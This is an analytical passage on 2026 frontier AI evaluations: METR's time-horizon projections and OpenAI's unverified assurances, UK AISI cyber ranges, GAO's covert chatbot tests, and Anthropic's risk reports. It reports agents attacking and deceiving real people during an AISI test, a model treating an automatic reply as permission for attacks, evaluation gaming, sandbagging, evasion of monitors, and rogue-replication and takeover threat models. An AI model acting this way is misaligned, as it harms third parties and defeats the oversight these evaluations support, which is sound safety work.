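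Real work is also harder for AI models than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with an 11.3-hour horizon and Codex-Max's slope would succeed at about 75% of METR's three-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and at 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times the OpenAI figure. The two kinds of task also differ in familiarity, because employees know the context of their own work and so need less time for it than METR's contractors would.

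Adding long tasks would make the upper range more reliable, but it is slow and expensive. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its task suite, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed humans on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. An upper limit is hard to establish when a model can do most of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

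The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the new suite, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Together, such changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same. The new estimate is within the old confidence interval, but METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

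METR revised the suite again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Improvement on tasks that a program can check evidently does not carry over fully to work that needs judgement.

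### Extending a verdict into the future

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it also wanted to assess the risk from later models. An AI system can cause some kinds of harm inside the company before its release, so a verdict on a finished product may come too late. METR concluded that further "incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous. It defined incremental development as an improvement no greater than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5, without important changes in the model's design or in what it could access. On the scale METR then used, that improvement was from 94 to 138 minutes.

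Under the definition, a verdict stayed valid only for small improvements in capability. METR later acknowledged that this was circular, because such a verdict gives little indication of whether the next improvement will be small. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead covered a fixed period, OpenAI's next six months of development.

The November report covers two threat models. One is the automation of AI research, in which AI systems make researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without AI, or otherwise set off a rapid increase in capabilities. The other is rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of humans and keeps them despite attempts to shut it down. METR regards both as precursors of an AI takeover and thinks the takeover risk is probably low without them, though it acknowledges there may be other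 routes.

METR left out misuse, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion. It also dropped sabotage by AI models inside the developer's own organisation, which it had assessed for GPT-5, though it still examined whether the model might tamper with evidence. METR explains that it had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and that a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with OpenAI. These are honest reasons, but they don't show that the risk of sabotage is low, and the low overall verdict doesn't cover it. Harmful action by AI agents inside their own developers became a main subject of METR's four-company report in 2026.

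METR's projection allowed for uncertainty about both the model's current task horizon and the rate of growth. METR repeatedly resampled its data, and for each sample calculated a horizon for Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. It then projected each sample forward as if the model had already existed for 60 days, in case OpenAI had used similarly capable models internally before the release. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which gave an upper estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable ways of calculating it would give less than 20 hours.

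METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either threat model, but did not say what horizon would be enough. For AI research, it argued that the time people need to supervise the work limits how much AI can speed it up. If reviewing and correcting an AI model's code takes 10% of the time needed to write it, AI can make the programmer at most ten times faster, however quickly it writes. If review takes 20%, the limit is five times. A tenfold speedup would therefore require AI systems so reliable that people hardly had to check them, and METR expected the horizon at an 80% success rate to be about a quarter as long as the horizon at 50%. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because the system would have to evade police and fraud investigators.

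METR also expected the test results to overstate practical ability. AI agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine, and METR's own study of experienced programmers in early 2025 had found little or no gain in productivity from AI. Naam's figures support this expectation. The gap he criticises makes METR's chart a poor forecast of AI research in practice but a more cautious upper bound for this threat model. The bound would be less cautious for tasks a computer can check automatically, such as finding flaws in software.

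METR collected some direct evidence about very long tasks by testing Codex-Max and an early version of it on two software projects that METR estimated would take a person more than 20 hours. The models failed all five attempts at each project. This is consistent with the fitted curve, which predicts only one or two successes in ten attempts.

### How the projection turned out

OpenAI's next models stayed well within the bound. Lee's comparison with Opus 4.6 puts METR's estimate for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, at about six hours. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report, gives 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 under the standard rule. METR measured both models on its new task suite, which tended to give recent models higher scores, so the change in tasks is unlikely to be why the projection held.

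Staying below a high ceiling is a weak test, though, since a projection of 100 hours would have passed it too. A rough central estimate is more informative. With a starting point of 2 hours 42 minutes and METR's 60-day allowance, a doubling time of seven months gives a little over five hours by mid-April, and a doubling time of four months gives almost nine. OpenAI's results were near the lower end of that range.

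The verdict would have been less accurate if readers had applied it to every developer. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours on the chart that METR updated in May. Mythos does not refute the projection, because METR used OpenAI's growth rate and limited its conclusion to OpenAI's models. But it does show that a government can learn little about the world's most capable models from a verdict on one company. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in June, after the six months had ended, and whether it exceeded the old ceiling depends on the scoring rule.

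None of these results tests the inference from a 20-hour time horizon to low risk. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is well below the tenfold threshold of 2025, but that threshold concerned how fast a company's researchers work, not how fast its models improve.

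METR's upper estimate also applied only if the existing trend continued. As the 97.5th percentile of a statistical model, it leaves a 2.5% chance of a higher result, not counting the chance of an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. If, for example, there were a 10% chance of such a break within six months, and it always pushed capabilities past the upper estimate, the total chance of exceeding that estimate would be about 12%. METR warned about trend breaks but gave no probability for them. It had also been making forward projections for only about eight months, so it had little record to judge those projections by.

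### OpenAI's assurances

In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR could not determine from its tests alone whether OpenAI had trained the model to hide its abilities, or whether a breakthrough was already under way. It therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the results were not misleading. For Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers but stated that it had not verified them and had assumed they were true. It did not say what would follow if an answer were false, but readers can work this out from how METR used each one.

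| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assurance | If the assurance were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not make the results misleading | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Both the scores and the model's written reasoning could mislead, and the projection could start too low |
| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering | Its abilities fit the growth in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed | METR could no longer argue that deliberate underperformance would probably leave traces |
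| The results agree with what OpenAI knows | OpenAI knew of no contrary evidence and had shared any methods known to improve performance drastically | The true task horizon could be far above 2 hours 42 minutes |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage safety work | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or give it security-critical functions without some human oversight | Even a model with modest abilities might interfere with safety work or evidence |
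| The 20-hour bound is reasonable | Confidential | The six-month verdict could lose its basis |

A false assurance would have weakened the argument that the model was safe, without showing that it was dangerous. METR would then have had to repeat tests, widen its estimates or withdraw the conclusion. Some of the other evidence also depended on the assurances. METR examined the model's reasoning in 81 transcripts and found no sign that it was underperforming on purpose. In an earlier test, METR's monitoring model had caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning. But if OpenAI had trained the model to keep signs of deliberate underperformance out of its reasoning, the clean transcripts would be very weak evidence.

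Outsiders have the least evidence for the last assurance, even though it supports the length of the validity period. METR chose the 60-day allowance before OpenAI told it anything about internal models, and confidential information later made it more confident in the 20-hour bound. If OpenAI had been using similar models for 180 days, the extra 120 days would raise the upper estimate from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 27 hours, assuming a doubling time of four months. That is well above the level METR had judged safe. An auditor could check this assumption about internal use against OpenAI's records of when it first used each model internally, but readers of the report have to trust METR's judgement of information they cannot see. Sato, a METR staff member, says METR removed even the exact wording of the checklist from the GPT-5 report, but that no redaction affected the conclusions.

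METR also had little time to examine the answers. It sent the checklist for Codex-Max on 5 November 2025 and received the most critical answers on 10 November. Two days later, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a first draft of the report on 14 November. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that it now prefers assessing a whole company regularly to judging single models at release. Regular assessments would let it revisit a developer's assurances after release, when there is more evidence to check them against.

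## Government tests: Britain's simulated cyberattacks and the US covert audit

METR had to take many of OpenAI's answers on trust. Two government bodies that tested frontier models in 2026 worked under quite different conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested capability. With the developers' cooperation, it switched off some of their safeguards to see how far a model could get in a simulated cyberattack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, posed as an ordinary customer without telling the developers. It tested the deployed product, meaning the model plus the filters and account monitoring used with it in public.

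### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. AISI built its ranges because shorter exercises test one skill at a time, whereas real intruders have to link dozens of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first look around to complete control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. According to TechInformed, the model starts with access to the network, which spans four subnets and is deliberately vulnerable.

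The range has no security staff watching for intruders, and it lacks defensive tools that many real networks have. Models are also not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the models in the table had ten attempts each. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation joined AISI for the test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

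| Model | Attempts that finished all 32 steps | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2 to 40% |

With ten attempts per model, most of these differences could be due to chance. The average number of steps completed is a little more informative, because it also counts progress in failed attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22.

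The two Mythos Preview entries are checkpoints, versions of one model from different points in its development. The gap between three and six completions is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI traces part of a public dispute about Mythos Preview to this difference. Some people argued that the model was hardly better than GPT-5.5, which was true of the early checkpoint, but Anthropic had given outside organisations the stronger one. A model's name alone therefore doesn't identify which version somebody tested.

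The token budget also affected the results. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. For its separate measure of cybersecurity task horizons, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, which it acknowledges understates what the models can do. Without that cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The low cap lets AISI compare models from different years, and the 100-million-token cap comes closer to showing what a determined attacker could achieve. Both choices are reasonable because AISI states the purpose of each.

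AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has gained access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Suppose defenders had an independent 5% chance of catching and stopping an intruder at each of the 32 steps. An intruder would get through all of them 19% of the time, so a model that finishes the undefended range in 60% of attempts would succeed in about 12%. If the chance of being caught were 1% per step, it would succeed in about 43%. Tests on the undefended range don't measure the chance of being caught, and a model that had to avoid detection might also choose other steps.

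Failures can mislead as well. The earlier Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computing, so its attempts showed very little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

### A network without a planted weakness

AISI warned in its first Mythos Preview post that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

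Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this test is above about 76%, at 95% confidence. Its typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

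Several conditions made the attack easier than AISI had meant it to be, or easier than a real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of them:

- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login details.
- No security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
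- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

Other conditions probably held the models back. They had no human guidance or internet access, and AISI thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could have improved the results. AISI therefore presents the results as a minimum. That is fair for the models' ability on this range, but not for their success against real companies, because the test had no security team, which could have stopped the attack.

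The National Cyber Security Centre was similarly cautious. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, a more definite cutoff than most official bodies set for other people's assessments.

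*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reached a less alarming conclusion. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings need not conflict, since "hardened" can describe very different levels of protection. Irregular also measured evasion, the ability to avoid detection, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra had succeeded every time. If both measurements are sound, GPT-6 Astra improved mainly at getting through unmonitored defences.

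### What "safeguards off" measures

Developers usually run their public models behind classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous activity. AISI has the cyber classifiers disabled for its tests because a blocked attempt would measure the filter rather than the model's own ability. That ability matters when a filter fails, and for users with special access and the developer's own staff. OpenAI similarly notes that its published results for GPT-6 Astra reflect a special level of access, not the default configuration that customers receive.

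Anyone can run a model without such filters if its weights are public. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot later released, finished The Last Ones within months of Mythos Preview. If the gap stays about the same, a test of today's best closed model with its safeguards off can therefore also serve as a rough forecast of what attackers will soon be able to run themselves.

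Switching off the classifiers does not remove the model's own training to refuse harmful requests or stay within its instructions. In July 2026, AISI found that it could not fully rely on that training. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models to compare an old range with a new one. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The runs took place in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a different evaluation.

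Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, which makes these percentages less informative. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

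AISI had deliberately left internet access open and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its intended limits. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets with open internet access and no classifiers. AISI accepts that its design partly enabled the behaviour. The open connection explains how the agents could reach real people, but not why they tried to deceive them. Some did so even in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

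AISI had based its precautions on a risk assessment for earlier generations of models, in which it judged open internet access acceptable. It concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also plans to have METR independently review the incident.

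In September AISI published a test of similar behaviour inside a simulation, where no action could reach a live system. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The classifiers were off again, but this test measured whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to attack, whereas on a range AISI asks the model to attack and measures whether it can.

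The wording of the instructions matters a great deal for that purpose. AISI tightened them by explicitly limiting the task to a list of local systems, but even then GPT-6 Astra now and then carried out a full attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor would presumably have refused permission, so the 29.2% figure applies to a set-up in which nobody refuses such requests.

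AISI considers evaluation awareness the main limitation, and it also complicated Anthropic's blackmail results. Comparing the three models is more useful than looking at any single rate because they all faced the same simulation, though a newer model may be better at recognising a simulation. AISI found information from past incidents valuable for designing such tests, but it regards finding failures that have never occurred as an open problem.

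### GAO's covert test

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that when AISI published the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. A capability test cannot establish how well those safeguards work. GAO examined safeguards directly in spring 2026, but it looked at other kinds of harm and older models.

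Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools. GAO released its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 18 November 2026, though it is dated 16 October. The investigators chose the four most-used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and two to one about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* confirms that GAO tested each platform once, without the developers' knowledge.

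All four platforms resisted at first, with refusals, deleted answers or account suspensions. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience to make plans, which they then checked through research, site visits and outside experts. GAO called the results largely viable. It did not test every instruction, and the answers contained errors, including inaccurate maps and a date when the supposed event was not taking place.

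GAO withheld the prompts and the methods of getting past the safeguards, and did not say which platform produced which result. GAO director Kevin Walsh told Cybernews that his colleagues had debated whether to publish at all (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). Withholding the methods is defensible because publishing them could help an attacker, but it also prevents outside researchers from repeating the test. In a letter quoted by Scripps News, Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards (*Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*).

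### The developers' objections

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that Anthropic doubted the test showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Cybernews states that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but GAO had no group doing the same task without them, which is a serious gap. Its investigators were also experienced, and GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user.

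OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. GAO pointed OpenAI to the description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. Both points can be true, because a plan may contain usable information from a chatbot and still be viable only because a person corrected the chatbot's mistakes.

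Google and OpenAI pointed out that GAO had tested older models. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The results were about half a year old by the time of publication. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. The method also favours the newer model, because a real attacker who met a refusal would change the request, as GAO's investigators did in the original test.

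GAO agreed with Anthropic that the audit tested the platforms at one point in time, used too few trials for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons between platforms. Assigning scenarios randomly kept the investigators from choosing an easy one for a particular platform, but because each platform got only one scenario, nobody can separate the platform's effect from the scenario's. Keeping the results anonymous at least prevents readers from ranking the platforms, which the evidence cannot support.

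### The two designs as evidence

The chance that somebody who tries to use a model for an attack will succeed can be split into three parts:

P = g × c × d

Here g is the chance of getting the model's help despite its safeguards, c is the chance that this help is enough to carry out the attack if nobody intervenes, and d is the chance that nobody stops it. In its cyber ranges, AISI removes the classifiers, which brings g close to 1, and estimates c by running the same task many times. GAO tested g and relied on experts' judgement for c. Neither measured d, because AISI's ranges had no security team and GAO did not follow a plan far enough to learn whether the police or anyone else would have noticed it. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, and GAO's test cannot show whether that would have been soon enough.

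| | AISI's cyber ranges | GAO's covert test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Cooperated and allowed AISI to disable classifiers | Did not know about the test |
| Trials | About ten per model on the same task | One per platform, across two scenarios |
| Measure of success | The model reaches a fixed goal in the simulation | Investigators and experts judge the information |
| Main gap | No security team that responds | No comparison with people who lack the chatbot |

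Multiplying GAO's result for g by AISI's for c would be a mistake, because the models and the harms differ. GAO's investigators collected advice from a chatbot, whereas AISI's agents carried out the attack themselves. Even a sound estimate of P would include the baseline risk.

GAO's four tests are strong evidence that the safeguards of these products did not reliably keep such information from a persistent user in spring 2026. A single success would have been enough to show that. The tests are much weaker evidence of how often safeguards fail. Even if they were four random trials of the same thing, four successes would be compatible with any true success rate above about 51%. AISI's repeated runs give a better estimate of a rate, but only for one artificial network.

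Covert testing also has an advantage over AISI's method, because a developer that doesn't know about a test cannot prepare for it or limit what the tester does. GAO then gave the companies a chance to respond and printed their letters in its report, so readers can see where they disagree with GAO. To answer Anthropic's objection, GAO would need to randomly assign people to work with either a chatbot or a search engine alone, and have experts judge the results without knowing which group produced them. With about 20 people in each group, such a trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 90%.

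## Anthropic's risk reports of 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". The British and American government tests each measured one part of the path from a model to harm, whereas a risk report is meant to combine what the models can do, how they tend to behave and which safeguards surround them into a single verdict. Anthropic had published its first risk report, a pilot, less than a year before the August estimate, and had since changed its pathways, its thresholds and the rules for the reports.

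### From the pilot to a regular report

The pilot covered what Anthropic calls sabotage risk, the risk that a misaligned model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months, drew on hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report with nine representative pathways. He adds that current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them.

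Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It did not think these general points were enough, so it also examined each pathway.

The pilot report relies largely on evidence available by 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent its main draft to reviewers. It covers Opus 4 and 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also claimed that its verdict would hold for future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had made a similar claim about "incremental development" after GPT-5. Both claims are reliable only if somebody checks that each new model falls within the limits.

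| Report | Models covered | Pathways | Verdict on sabotage or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, plus future models within a stated scope | 9 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low |
| Update, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6, plus "other pathways" | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
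| August 2026 | Models in use on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2 | 8 | Low |

The number of pathways is a poor measure of coverage, because one broad pathway can replace two narrow ones. Anthropic also renamed the threat, from "sabotage" in the February report to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. A reader comparing the two ratings therefore has to check whether they describe the same risk.

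New models also arrived faster than reports. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February. The February report's section on automated research covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In April, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview separately and warned that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

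### What the policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets the rules for these reports. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. The August report came 171 days after the February one.

A report covers every model that Anthropic has released by the coverage date. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this threshold, and Anthropic judges whether other internal models do.

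The coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this allowance in version 3.4, one week before the coverage date of 15 July, and used all 30 days by publishing on 14 August. It explained that it wanted reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, without having to add very recent changes at short notice. Those aims are reasonable, but the allowance makes the evidence older. If the next report came six months after the August one, readers would by then be relying on evidence seven months old.

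Between risk reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier ones. The August verdict applies only to the models of 15 July, so how long it remains valid depends on how promptly Anthropic recognises that a new model is more dangerous.

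Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to explain how the company chose its threat models. For each threat model, the report must describe the evidence and safeguards and assess the absolute risk that remains after those safeguards. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks and state where the company departed from the safeguards it had described before. The policy does not require a numerical probability or a time horizon for the harm.

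The misalignment threshold refers to sabotage that makes a "later global catastrophe" substantially more likely, without specifying how much later. An act of sabotage therefore counts even if the catastrophe comes years afterwards, which avoids one problem with short harm horizons. But nobody can check an estimate of this risk by waiting a year to see whether a catastrophe occurs.

Anthropic's experts write the report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. At least 200 employees must receive an unredacted copy, whereas before version 3.4 of the policy all staff with regular clearance received one.

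The minimum requirement for external review applies only if a report covers "highly capable" models and its public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the requirement depends partly on Anthropic's own judgment. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and Anthropic has sought reviews of reports on models that it had not judged to have crossed that threshold.

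### How the August report adds up the risk

The misalignment assessment focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and do other engineering work. The company considers it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview was.

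Internal use matters because, according to Anthropic's policy, a model used throughout an AI company could manipulate how the company trains and deploys later models, or tamper with the evidence about their safety. Similar dangers could later arise in governments. Anthropic divides this threat into eight pathways and distinguishes between harm from its own use of the models and harm from customers' use. It treats diffuse sandbagging separately from other reversible threats. A model that sandbags diffusely does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, so there may be no single incident to notice.

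The total risk has three parts:

R = R(listed pathways) + R(unlisted pathways) + R(engineered misalignment)

Engineered misalignment is when someone deliberately gives a model harmful goals. It needs its own term in the sum because evidence that ordinary training rarely produces such goals does little to rule out someone producing them on purpose. Anthropic supports the sum with eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the others address particular parts of the risk.

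| Part of the risk | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low (2), and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe (5) |
| Unknown misalignment in particular contexts | Expected harm is low (4), and safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe (5) |
| Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (3), and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe (6) |
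| Pathways not on the list | The threat modelling is sufficient (7) |
| Engineered misalignment | The risk is low (8) |

Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards against pervasive misalignment than against the other kinds, so its argument there relies mainly on Claim 3. If, for illustration, "very unlikely" means 2% and the safeguards would stop such a model 60% of the time, the chance of failure is 0.8%. Halving the 2% would reduce that chance to 0.4%, as would raising the safeguards' success rate from 60% to 80%.

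Anthropic bases Claim 3 on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the actual training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. None alone supports a stronger conclusion than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines them to reach "very unlikely", which is justified only to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason.

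Suppose one kind of evidence leaves a 20% chance of misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4. If a second, independent kind is four times as likely to look reassuring when the model is safe as when it is misaligned, the odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. A third independent kind of the same strength lowers the chance to about 1.5%. But if a misaligned model that hides its goals would look equally good on every measure, the chance stays at 20%. An auditor should therefore ask which single deception would defeat several kinds of evidence at once. Anthropic mentions related limitations that would weaken several of its claims together, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

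Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment. A language model is an inexpensive way to find gaps in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence that models from the same developer are trustworthy.

### Whether eight pathways are enough

Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, covers everything Anthropic did not list. The claim is unusually hard to establish because, as Jackson and colleagues had found, the field has no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient.

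There is a good argument that a representative list of pathways might be enough. Most of the other claims concern the model itself, not any particular pathway. A model with no dangerous goals and little ability to act covertly is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through a pathway nobody thought of.

But in the pilot Anthropic had considered its general points about goals and abilities insufficient without an analysis of individual pathways. Its safeguards also depend on which dangers it anticipates, because a team builds monitoring for those. As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of a serious attempt is 1% through listed pathways, where safeguards stop 90% of attempts, and 0.5% through unlisted ones, where they stop half. The remaining risk would be 0.1% for the listed pathways and 0.25% for the unlisted ones, so the unlisted pathways would account for most of the risk even though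 attempts through them are rarer.

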